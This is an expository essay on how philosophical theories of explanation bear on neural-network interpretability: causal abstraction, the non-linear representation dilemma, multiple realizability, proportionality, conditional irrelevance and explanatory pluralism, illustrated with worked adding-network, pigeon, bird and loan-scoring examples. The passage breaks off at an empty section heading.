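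Different methods suit different questions. A saliency map helps show what a classifier does, but it helps explain why only if a person can recognize something in the highlighted pixels. In an old and probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks only because the friendly ones had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under clouds. A saliency map of that network's input would probably have highlighted the sky.

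For the how-question, Zednik discusses networks that Hupkes and colleagues trained to evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One strategy works out each bracket as it closes: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another keeps a running total and flips signs where necessary: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both give the same answer, so testing the final answers could not tell them apart. But just after the network reads the 3, the first strategy has reached −1 and the second has reached 6. The researchers trained small networks called diagnostic classifiers to read these intermediate values from the main network's activity. The results fitted the running total better.

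This is evidence about the algorithm, but a classifier can find information that the network never uses. Williams and colleagues describe a similar objection to early searches for "beliefs" in language models. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a state that carries information about the truth counts as a belief only if it also affects what the model does. To find out whether a network uses an intermediate value, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

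The where-question is less clear for neural networks than for cash registers. Zednik takes it to be about physical hardware, such as the special chips in some self-driving cars. Interpretability researchers mostly stop at neurons and weights, which are numbers in a program. Rabiza treats neurons as mathematical abstractions that ultimately belong to the hardware, and quotes Olah's comparison of a network's parameters to a compiled program running on an exotic virtual machine. Neurons are therefore the implementation relative to a learned algorithm, but the program relative to a chip. Marr's scheme still works if researchers say which two descriptions they are relating.

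### Swapping a running total

Causal abstraction makes the relation between a network and an algorithm precise. It is a mapping under which interventions on the network match interventions on the simpler algorithm. Changing something in the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same answer as translating the change first and then running the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. They then run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the internal state that supposedly holds S, which should now represent 9. Finally, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the recorded state. If the proposal is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

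If the output is still 6, the state does not affect the answer. If it is 15, the state probably holds the whole total. But an output of 12 doesn't show that the state holds a + b, because with these numbers a state that holds b + c would also give 12, as 1 + 11. A different second input separates the possibilities:

| What the inserted state holds | Output with state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with state from (4, 6, 10) |
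|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The running total may not be in any single neuron. Suppose the middle layer has two neurons with activities u = S + 2c and v = S − 2c, and the output is (3u + v)/4. For (1, 2, 3), u is 9, v is −3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), u is 21, v is −3 and the output is 15. Inserting the second run's u into the first run gives 15, and inserting its v gives 6, so neither neuron passes the test. But S is the average of u and v. Raising that average from 3 to 9 while leaving c at 3 changes u to 15, v to 3 and the output to 12.

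The general condition, for every intervention i in the set under consideration, is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the values of all of a model's variables when the model runs. The map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. In the example, τ turns u = 15 and v = 3 into S = 9 and c = 3, and ω turns the change to the two neurons into "set S to 9".

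### From matching interventions to explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this condition to define what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. The definition's first step redescribes the system's state in new variables without losing information, as when u and v become S and c. The second step groups the new variables and ignores differences that don't matter to the algorithm. The system implements the algorithm if the result satisfies the condition.

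The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two squares and two stars get "yes", and so do a square with a star and a moon with a sun. Two squares followed by a moon and a sun get "no". A natural algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Some researchers had doubted that neural networks could learn such a task in a general way.

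Geiger and other collaborators had earlier trained a network that could do this and looked for the two verdicts inside it. They did not find the verdicts in separate groups of neurons, but the algorithm fitted when they rotated the space of a layer's activity, which amounts to measuring the activity along new axes.

Geiger and colleagues hold that such a match is explanatory because explanations should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The algorithm shows what the network would have answered if it had computed that the first pair matched. On their account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. If the adding network's state for S were 9 when a was 1 and b was 2, the network would be misrepresenting the sum, which would help explain why it answered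 12.

This improves on mutual manipulability. Craver's test checks only whether a part and the whole change together, whereas an interchange intervention tests a prediction of the exact output. A random quarter of a layer would very likely fail this test for any interesting algorithm. But the first step of the definition lets people redescribe the network, and the result depends heavily on which redescriptions they may use.

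### When every algorithm fits

Another adding network has a neuron, t, that adds all three numbers at once, and the output copies t. A second neuron, w, holds a copy of c that nothing later uses. This network doesn't seem to compute a + b first, but we can define a variable S as t − w, which equals a + b. For (1, 2, 3), t is 6, w is 3 and S is 3. Setting S to 9 while c stays at 3 means setting t to 12, which makes the output 12. Described this way, the network passes every test for computing a + b first. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same structure, and acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really implement the algorithm.

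Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a general problem. If there are no limits on the redescription, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
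3. At every layer, some state would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state, and so compute the values the algorithm's variables should have. The third means that for any answer the algorithm would give after a swap, the map can produce a state that makes the network give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting.

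The theorem's fifth assumption rules out networks that fail the task, so the theorem does not show that "any network matches any algorithm", as people sometimes summarize it. The evidence about such networks comes from experiments. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues compared a linear map with more flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks. With the linear map, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With the flexible maps, it fitted nearly perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. The flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, though guessing is right only half the time on this task.

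They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly under a flexible map. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but under a sufficiently complex map it matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

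A model with random weights has learned nothing about who gives mangoes to whom, so the map must have supplied most of the algorithm, and the model little more than a distinct state for each sentence.

This has limits in practice. One algorithm for the task with pairs copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small, so a map can exist even if nobody can find it. A map for the language task also had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not been trained on.

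A similar problem arose in philosophy in 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that on a simple definition of computing, any ordinary object runs every program. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If we label the first state with the first step of a program, the second with the second step, and so on, the rock counts as having run the program. David Chalmers replied that a real computer has separate parts for the separate parts of the program's state, and that it would also have gone through the right steps if the input had been different. The rock meets neither requirement. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger triviality argument because causal abstraction already includes requirements like these.

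### Which mappings to allow

Most interpretability research allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the language model's performance did. This suggests that the maps were picking up something the model had learned, but the researchers could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps on that basis.

The restriction to linear maps can also be too strict or too permissive. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored the symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but a rule that forbids nonlinear maps would make one hard to find. Allowing every reversible linear map, however, would let the second adding network pass, because the definition S = t − w is linear.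 Allowing only rotations would exclude it, though it's hard to see a reason to prefer rotations except that they have worked well.

Another proposal is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about diagnostic classifiers, which can also learn a task themselves instead of revealing what a network has learned, and never agreed on how to balance the two. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they recommend choosing a compromise between accuracy and complexity case by case.

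Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation. They argue that people rarely want to explain only the cases they have already examined. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child really does this by comparing two verdicts, and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to solve a version with arrows. A good explanation of a network should likewise predict what the network will do with new inputs. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find meaningful variables in language models and could then better predict the models' behavior on altered versions of a task.

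This proposal seems the most convincing, because it would rule out the map in the mango case, which performed well on familiar names but failed on new ones. But the new cases have to differ in a way that is relevant to the algorithm, and researchers have to decide in advance what that is. Sutter and colleagues always tested their maps on examples not used in training, and even the maps for random networks did well as long as the names were familiar. The requirement also would not obviously settle the dispute about the adding network that keeps a spare copy of c, because S = t − w works for any three numbers.

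### One system at a time

All these tests give new inputs to the same system. Suppose that many swaps, with numbers of every size, show that a network computes a + b first. Another network, trained from different random weights, might add all three numbers at once and produce identical outputs. The more abstract description, "it adds three numbers", is true of both networks, while "it adds the first two numbers first" may be true of only one. But one has to examine the second network to know that even the more abstract description applies to it.

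The same is true of parts. Craver explains that a claim about a type of thing, such as "the human brain has two hemispheres", means that individual brains typically have them. Anatomists can make this claim because they have examined many brains. Knowing that a hemisphere is one level below a brain did not help them establish it. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn that their conclusions about levels of mechanisms do not apply to other kinds of level, such as those based on size or scientific discipline.

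The same caution applies to levels of generality. Even with a complete account of the dog-head circuit, we would not know whether any other network has one. Attribution graphs are narrower still, since each one traces how a language model arrived at its response to a single prompt. Researchers have to compare networks to find out whether they share a mechanism. To explain why they share it, researchers would also need information about training or data that no description of one finished network contains.

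## The view that general explanations do not need the details

If a shop uses a network to add up prices, one can explain why the totals are right without knowing whether the network adds the first two prices first. Many philosophers think that general explanations in most sciences are like this. They call such explanations autonomous because one can give them without describing how the underlying parts produce the result. According to Robertson and Wilson, the orthodox view is now that the best explanations need not be at the most fundamental level. If this is right for machine learning, someone could explain why networks like InceptionV1 do well on new photos without knowing any of their circuits.

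### A peg that doesn't fit

Hilary Putnam gave a famous example in his 1975 essay *Philosophy and our mental life*. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole because its sides are shorter than the hole's. It doesn't go through the round hole because the diagonal of its face, about 1.33 inches, is longer than the hole's diameter. This geometric explanation works for wood, steel or plastic, as long as the peg and the board are rigid.

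In principle, one could also deduce the result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because it hides the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones. He assumed that being able to deduce a system's behavior from its particles doesn't mean one can explain it that way, whereas Hempel's covering-law model implies that it does. Lugg discusses Putnam's premise critically in *Putnam on reductionism*.

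Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with more detail than anyone wants is still an explanation. The story about particles describes something that affects whether the peg fits, unlike the claim that the peg doesn't fit because it is green. Similarly, chemists who find out which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer have helped explain why smoking causes it, even if different brands contain different carcinogens.

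Putnam's defenders might say that the particles could have been different without affecting the result, as long as the peg and the holes kept their dimensions. That is also true of the color, so this test doesn't distinguish the particles from the color. The opposite test is impossible, because nobody can change the dimensions while keeping every particle the same.

Sober seems to be right about single events. InceptionV1's weights and the pixels of the corgi photo do produce the label, so an explanation that lists them all is relevant, though unwieldy. Putnam also argued that the geometric explanation is better because it is more general and scientists look for general laws. Sober answers that there may be laws about particles too, so the search for laws is no reason to prefer either explanation.

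### Money and jade

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that whole sciences are autonomous. One example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Reducing this law to physics would require a bridge principle that states in physical terms what a payment is. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed checks. A physical description of all payments would have to list every kind of money that could exist, joined by "or". Fodor thought it very unlikely that any law of physics would apply to exactly the things on that list.

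Fodor did not deny that every payment is a physical event. He argued that physics can cover everything economics covers without economics reducing to physics, and he called this an empirical matter that could have turned out otherwise.

The argument relies on multiple realization, in which the same higher-level property arises from different lower-level arrangements. Low test error is certainly an example, since models with different weights can compute the same function. Networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, may be another.

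*Multiple Realizability*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an early objection that the different arrangements might have something in common after all. The molecules of a gas can have the same average kinetic energy in countless ways, yet the bridge principle for temperature is a short formula rather than a list of those ways. Test error also has an exact formula, the number of mistakes the network makes on the test photos. Nagel's first condition, connectability, is therefore easier to meet for test error than in economics. But this formula only restates what test error is. Nagel also required a derivation, and Fodor could still doubt that any law about weights picks out the accurate networks without testing them.

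Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used multiple realization to argue against the sciences it was supposed to protect. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested so far is green, but every piece is also jadeite, we have learned nothing about the color of nephrite, so jade is a poor subject for a law. The same may be true of pain if it is one physical state in humans and a different one in Martians. Kim concluded that such psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes and rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, accepts that Kim found a flaw in the argument from multiple realization, but thinks that much of the case against reduction survives. Fodor's own defense led to the question that Loewer (2009) uses as a title, *Why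 is there anything except physics?*

A multiply realized property such as low test error can support some generalizations but not others, so Kim's worry applies to only some claims about networks. Suppose two networks have the same low test error, but one recognizes dogs by their ears and snouts and the other by the grass around them. Someone who had studied only networks of the first kind might conclude that accurate networks can recognize a corgi in the snow, which would be like inferring the color of nephrite from jadeite. But if a network does well on a large random sample of photos, it will probably do well on another sample from the same source, however it works.

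### A pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be specific enough for its effect and no more, a standard he called proportionality. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. It seems true that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, but it is better to say that it pecked because the target was red.

By this test, "colored" is too general, because the pigeon would not have pecked if the target had been colored but not red. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet.

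Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this standard picks the wrong level when stated in terms of variables. Suppose it requires only that each value of the cause go with a different value of the effect. Then "scarlet rather than cyan" does as well as "red rather than not red", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan. If the standard also requires the cause to cover all the possibilities, "red" does better. But the pigeon would presumably also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. "A red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers even more possibilities, so by this standard it should be the best explanation, even though it explains very little about why the pigeon pecked this time.

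Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers that the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. Here is what one can infer from each explanation alone about changes to the target's color:

| Why the pigeon pecked | If only the color changed to cyan | To green | To crimson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet rather than cyan | No peck | Unknown | Unknown |
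| Red rather than not red | No peck | No peck | Peck |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation rather than none of these | Unknown | Unknown | Peck |

"Red" gives us everything that "scarlet rather than cyan" does and more. The long explanation covers more cases than "red" does, but it omits the fact that changing the color alone would have prevented the peck. It leaves open whether someone was tickling the pigeon at the time, and if someone was, changing the color would have made no difference.

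Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, adds that color and tickling are separate variables that an experimenter can change independently. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to the color but not to the tickling. Combining them into one variable loses that information.

These replies work for explaining a particular peck. But Blanchard concedes that if the question is why pigeons peck in general, a list of all the ways to make them peck is a good answer. The right amount of detail therefore depends partly on how general the question is.

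### Why different materials behave alike

Robert Batterman's argument for autonomy comes from physics. As a liquid heats up in a sealed container, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapor shrinks, and at a critical temperature it disappears. Just below that temperature, the density difference is proportional to the number of degrees left to the critical temperature, raised to a power of about 0.33. In what physicists call universality, the power is the same for fluids made of very different molecules, and the magnetization of certain magnets disappears in the same way.

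Deriving the power for each fluid from its own molecules would give the right number every time, but it wouldn't explain why the number is always the same. Batterman treats that as a separate question, and argues that answering it requires showing why the differences between the molecules don't matter.

Physicists show this with renormalization. They replace small blocks of the material with averages, rescale the result so that each block is the size of an original unit, and repeat. Each round removes some small-scale detail. After many rounds, the descriptions of different materials become nearly the same, and the power follows from what those descriptions share. A few features still matter, including the number of dimensions of space.

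The bell curve arises in a similar way. If we add two independent copies of a random quantity with an average of zero and divide by √2, the variance, or spread, stays the same. The skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, falls by a factor of √2, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how its tails compare with a bell curve's, falls by a factor of 2. Repeating this step ten times combines 1,024 copies and divides the original skewness by 32 and the excess kurtosis by 1,024. So the total of 1,024 tosses of a biased coin has almost the same bell shape as the total of 1,024 rolls of a die, once we adjust both for their average and spread.

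Showing that an explanation does not need the details requires a theory that includes them, so a reductionist could say that the explanation's autonomy is only apparent. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, replies that autonomy comes in degrees, like that of a region that governs itself in some matters but depends on the state for others. Biologists can mostly ignore quantum mechanics, even though atoms would not be stable without it. This partial autonomy is compatible with reduction, and with Loewer's earlier objection that the physical facts determine all the others and so leave no room for full autonomy.

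### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward makes this kind of autonomy precise. Let X be the higher-level variables, Y the lower-level variables and E the effect to be explained. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things are true:

1. Some intervention on X changes E.
2. Some intervention on Y changes E.
3. Once interventions have fixed X, setting Y to any values consistent with X leaves E unchanged.

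In practice, X should also involve far fewer numbers than Y. For a gas in a rigid container, X could be the temperature, Y the positions and velocities of the molecules, and E the pressure. If one molecule speeds up from 3 to 5 units while another of the same mass slows from 4 to 0, their total kinetic energy is unchanged, since 9 + 16 = 25 + 0, and so are the temperature and the pressure. There are rare exceptions. If every molecule moved parallel to one wall, none would hit it, so the gas would exert no pressure on that wall. Woodward therefore also accepts weaker versions, in which the condition holds for almost all values of Y, or in which X accounts for most of the variation in E.

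This condition requires every value of Y consistent with X to produce the same effect. It is stronger than multiple realization, which requires only that some different values of Y produce the same value of X. It helps with Kim's problem by specifying when a property with many realizations can support a law about a given effect.

Woodward's conclusion is more modest than Putnam's. If the condition holds, explaining E by X is no worse than explaining it by Y, but it needn't be better. A list of every shade of color, with whether the pigeon pecks at each, would capture everything that "red" does. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that Woodward therefore gives up on showing that higher-level explanations are superior. His claim is still about the world, not only about human limitations. He quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who note that if small details always mattered,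 modeling a bulldozer would require modeling its quarks.

Covering more cases doesn't automatically make an explanation better either. The philosopher Brad Weslake argues that the gas law explains more deeply because it would hold even in physically impossible cases, for example if molecules obeyed Newton's laws instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward replies that the law would also hold if little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, but that this adds nothing to our understanding of real gases. The law explains real gases because real molecules have the few general features it depends on.

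### What "level" means on this view

Woodward thinks that talk of levels is just a way to make local claims about conditional irrelevance, each about particular variables and a particular effect. His example in *Downward Causation and Levels* is a molecule, which contains both electrons and atomic nuclei. For most purposes, a chemist needs to know only the mass and charge of a nucleus and can ignore the forces that hold it together, but not the electromagnetic forces on the electrons. So knowing that something is part of the molecule doesn't settle whether its details matter.

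Whether the details matter can also depend on the effect being explained. Temperature and volume may be enough to explain a gas's pressure, but explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics. No fixed boundary between a higher and a lower level would fit both effects. When the same few variables make the details irrelevant to many effects, people find it useful to group those variables into a level. Woodward allows that scientists also use "level" for parts and wholes, or for what they can calculate, and doubts that any single definition covers every use.

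### The same network with another seed

Suppose engineers train InceptionV1 a hundred times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training photos. Every weight comes out different, but the test error is always between 10.0% and 10.4%. Changing the data, the architecture or the training recipe, by contrast, can move the error anywhere from 8% to 40%. (These numbers are made up.)

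Here X is the data, architecture and recipe, Y is the weights, and E is the test error. Training on fewer photos would raise the error, which meets the first condition. Scrambling the weights would also raise it, which meets the second. The third holds approximately, but only if the weights "consistent with" the recipe are the ones that training would produce with some seed. The restriction is needed because scrambling a network's weights after training does not change how it was trained, whereas slowing down all of a gas's molecules does change its temperature. It is therefore safer to say that the seed is irrelevant than to say that the weights are.

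Now let E be the set of photos that a network gets wrong. Two of the networks might each misclassify 100 of 1,000 test photos but share only 60 of those mistakes, which leaves 80 photos that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If the corgi is among them, the data, architecture and recipe cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for both networks. One has to look at the weights or the seed that led to them. But if all hundred networks label the corgi "dog", the seed may be irrelevant even to that single label. So an explanation's autonomy from the details depends on what is being explained, and explaining something narrow doesn't always require them.

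A badly chosen X can make irrelevance trivial. If we fix F, the function that pairs every photo with a label, then further changes to the weights cannot affect any label. But F already includes the corgi's label, so it does not help explain that label. Woodward rules out such a choice by requiring causes and effects to be distinct variables, whose values do not logically constrain each other.

The hundred training runs would show that the seed hardly affects the test error, but not why. Why it hardly matters is Batterman's second question, which he and Woodward have since examined for deep networks.

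Part of Woodward's case for higher-level explanations is harder to apply to machine learning. He counts only explanations that someone can actually produce, and nobody can derive the stock market's behavior from particle physics. But a computer can calculate the corgi's label from the pixels and weights almost instantly, and can repeat the calculation with any weight changed. Woodward accepts that a derivation can count as produced even if no human can follow it. So defenders of autonomy in machine learning usually cannot say that the detailed explanation of a label is unavailable. They have to show that the details make no difference, and an experiment that shows this for test error does not settle it for other effects.

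## The view that explanations form no single hierarchy

People who hold that general explanations do not need the details still think of explanations as higher or lower. In *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*, Potochnik (2021) argues that they should give up the idea of levels too, because it misdescribes how explanations are related and hides how much the choice among them depends on the research project.

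### Poverty is not made of brain chemistry

Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira, in *Patterns in cognitive phenomena and pluralism of explanatory styles*, mention research on criminal behavior that examines activity in brain regions, personality traits such as sensitivity to rejection, and the places where crimes happen. These explanations do not necessarily form a stack with the brain at the bottom and society at the top. The philosopher John Bickle holds that if poverty influences behavior, it must do so through biochemical mechanisms in neurons. Even if he is right, the biochemical changes are effects of poverty, not parts of it. Explanations that cite poverty and those that cite biochemistry therefore describe different causes of the crime, one of which may affect the other, rather than the same cause in more and less detail.

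The best-known examples of levels look different. In a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024), Potochnik suggests that this is because philosophers made up the lower-level explanations. No scientist studies the atomic structure of one particular peg or has a physical theory of payments in shell beads.

Machine learning only partly fits a hierarchy of wholes and parts. Researchers study both networks and the circuits that are parts of them. But one person might explain the corgi's label by the training photos that influenced it, and another by the dog-head circuit. The photos are related to the circuit as poverty is to the brain, because they helped cause the circuit but are not parts of it.

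Some answers are strictly ordered. Räz points out that a full account of the function F entails the answer to every question about what F would do with a different input. A critic of levels can accept this and deny only that such cases form a single hierarchy. Defenders of levels often reply that they need only a partial ordering, in which some explanations are neither higher nor lower than others. Potochnik answers that we learn very little from such an ordering if most pairs are incomparable.

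### Patterns chosen for a purpose

In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik proposes replacing levels with causal patterns. An explanation describes something the outcome depends on and the range of circumstances in which that dependence holds. For example, a cup of coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in a 70-degree office. A longer explanation could trace how it cooled from 170 degrees through evaporation, conduction and so on, but might not reveal that a cup of cold tea would have ended up at 70 degrees too.

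Most events fit several patterns. Flocks of Harris sparrows contain both dark and pale birds. Dark birds drive pale ones away from food but risk injury when they meet each other. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained the mixture with game theory. In the usual version of the model, the food is worth V and an injury costs C. Two dark birds get (V − C)/2 each on average, a dark bird takes all of V from a pale one, and two pale birds share it. Let V be 2 and C be 10, and let a fifth of the flock be dark:

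- A dark bird gets 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8.
- A pale bird gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

With more dark birds it would pay to be pale, and with fewer it would pay to be dark, so the flock stays mixed.

This model assumes that color is heritable without specifying how. Another biologist might explain the same mixture by genes whose effect on the feathers depends on the bird's surroundings, such as the number of aggressive birds nearby. Both biologists are asking why flocks are mixed rather than uniform, so their explanations differ in research program rather than in the contrast they explain. No modeling technique combines the two explanations, so the second cannot be inserted into the first.

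Potochnik puts the influence of an inquirer's interests at the center of the theory of explanation, while many philosophers treat it as an afterthought. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also puts it at the center, starting from a theory of conversation and trying to derive the familiar virtues of good explanations from it.

This doesn't mean that any true causal statement will do. Certain gene variants make people under social stress more likely to take up smoking, but "Laura has the variant" hardly explains why Laura started. Potochnik requires the causes in an explanation, C_expl, to make the event E about as probable as its full causal history C did:

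Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C)

If Laura's whole history made smoking 90% likely and the variant alone makes it 25% likely (invented figures), the variant is not enough.

### Nests rather than layers

If the world were divided into layers, explanations might be ordered the same way. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, accept that wholes have parts and that the properties of wholes depend on lower-level properties, but they deny that this sorts things into layers. For example, an ecosystem contains populations of animals but also molecules of waste that affect it directly, and a tissue contains cells but also the large molecules that hold them together.

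A property of a whole may also depend on things outside it. For example, a fish's camouflage as a fallen leaf depends on its shape and color, on the leaves in the stream, and on predators that hunt by sight in daylight. A network's low test error likewise depends on the test photos as well as the weights, so even a complete description of the network's parts isn't enough to determine whether it generalizes.

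Levels of mechanisms have a related problem. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik credits the philosopher Markus Eronen with showing that they provide no way to compare parts of different mechanisms, or even different parts of the same one. Suppose a network's car circuit contains a wheel circuit, which contains some curve detectors, and its ball circuit contains the same curve detectors directly. The curve detectors are then two levels below the car circuit but one level below the ball circuit, so they have no single level in the network. Potochnik calls such orderings nests. Eronen concluded in 2015 that scientists would do better to discuss composition and scale separately.

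Potochnik and McGill also recommend scale, meaning the size of the area or the length of time studied. Two species of bird can avoid each other at a scale of 10 meters, because they compete for nesting sites, but occur together at a scale of 10 kilometers, because both like coniferous forest. Ecologists have to find out which causes matter at which scale.

Woodward is less hostile to levels but agrees that the word has several meanings. Levels can be based on composition, on conditional irrelevance or on what people can feasibly calculate, and these can divide the same network differently. A neuron is at a lower level than the network by composition, but an explanation of the corgi's label cannot ignore the neuron if switching it off changes that label. The label is easy to calculate from the weights, but the error on all possible photos is not, though both concern the same weights. Woodward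 thinks the meanings coincide often enough for levels to be useful, and places his view closer to that of William Wimsatt, a leading defender of levels, than to the skeptics'.

### One rejection, three questions

Which explanation to give depends on its purpose. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by the formula 2 × income − 3 × debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves scores of 30 or more. It fitted the weights 2 and 3 to 10,000 loans drawn at random from last year's records, which cover a recession. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores 60 − 36 = 24, so the bank rejects the application. The bank's previous model, fitted before the recession, had a debt weight of 2 and would have given a score of 36.

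Three people ask why the model said no:

| Who asks | The contrast | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Rather than yes, as for a slightly different application | The debt is 12; at 10, the score would have been 30 |
| Engineer | Rather than yes, as the previous model would have said | Loans from the recession raised the debt weight from 2 to 3 |
| Theorist | Rather than an answer that varied with the sample of loans | With two weights and 10,000 loans, the debt weight hardly varies between samples |

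All three answers could be true. For instance, if the debt weight stays between 2.9 and 3.1, the score stays between 22.8 and 25.2, and the applicant is rejected whichever sample is used.

Now suppose the engineer says instead that a clerk mistyped 50 debts while preparing the sample, and that these errors alone raised the debt weight from 2 to 3. A few extreme values can change a fitted line a lot. The applicant's answer is still correct, because this model would still have approved the application with a debt of 10. But the theorist's answer is now doubtful. Another sample, without the clerk's errors, would give a debt weight near 2 and a score near 36, so the model would approve the application.

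At least one of the two is wrong, even though they asked different questions and the theorist's explanation is much more general. Correcting the 50 entries and refitting the formula would show who is wrong.

### Räz's pluralism and its limits

Räz is a pluralist about both interpretability in machine learning and explanation in philosophy. There are several notions of interpretability, because people want to explain different parts of a learning system to different audiences. Philosophers also have several notions of explanation, none of which is generally accepted. Räz argues that the variety in one area doesn't carry over to the other in any simple way. Machine learning is not the same thing as science, so its explanations needn't vary just because scientific ones do. A method can also fit a philosopher's model of explanation without explaining well. For example, deducing a flagpole's height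 from its shadow fits Hempel's model, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

The loan example illustrates the mismatch. All three answers describe what would have happened if something had been different, so they fit one notion of explanation, but they draw on different parts of the learning system. Conversely, an explanation of the single type M → ŷ might be a deduction, such as the calculation of the score, or a causal claim about the effect of switching off a neuron.

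Räz requires that an explanation rest on facts and that people be able to grasp it, at least after training or with guidance. These requirements are hard to satisfy together. The complete history of the bank's model, with all 10,000 loans, is factual but too large to take in, while "Your finances were too weak" is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything the applicant could use. Simplifying usually distorts something, and Räz asks that people at least label the distortions. That is awkward with laypeople, because listing every distortion brings back the overload that simplifying was meant to prevent.

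The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to simplified explanations of opaque models because they are bound to be wrong in places, and recommends models that people can understand directly. Räz worries that such a model might predict less well, and so be less faithful to the world. But recent results suggest the loss is small for data in tables, the usual form of loan applications. Räz concludes that in such cases the understandable model is better.

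Requiring explanations to be based on facts also limits how much the questioner can decide. Bas van Fraassen held that context settles what an explanation must address, and Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this could let almost anything count as an explanation. Räz replies that the applicant can choose to ask which nearby applications would have succeeded, but the model's decision boundary determines the answer. Räz hopes researchers will eventually have a short list of reasonable requests and acceptable answers to each, though nobody has one yet.

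### Kitcher's case for fewer patterns

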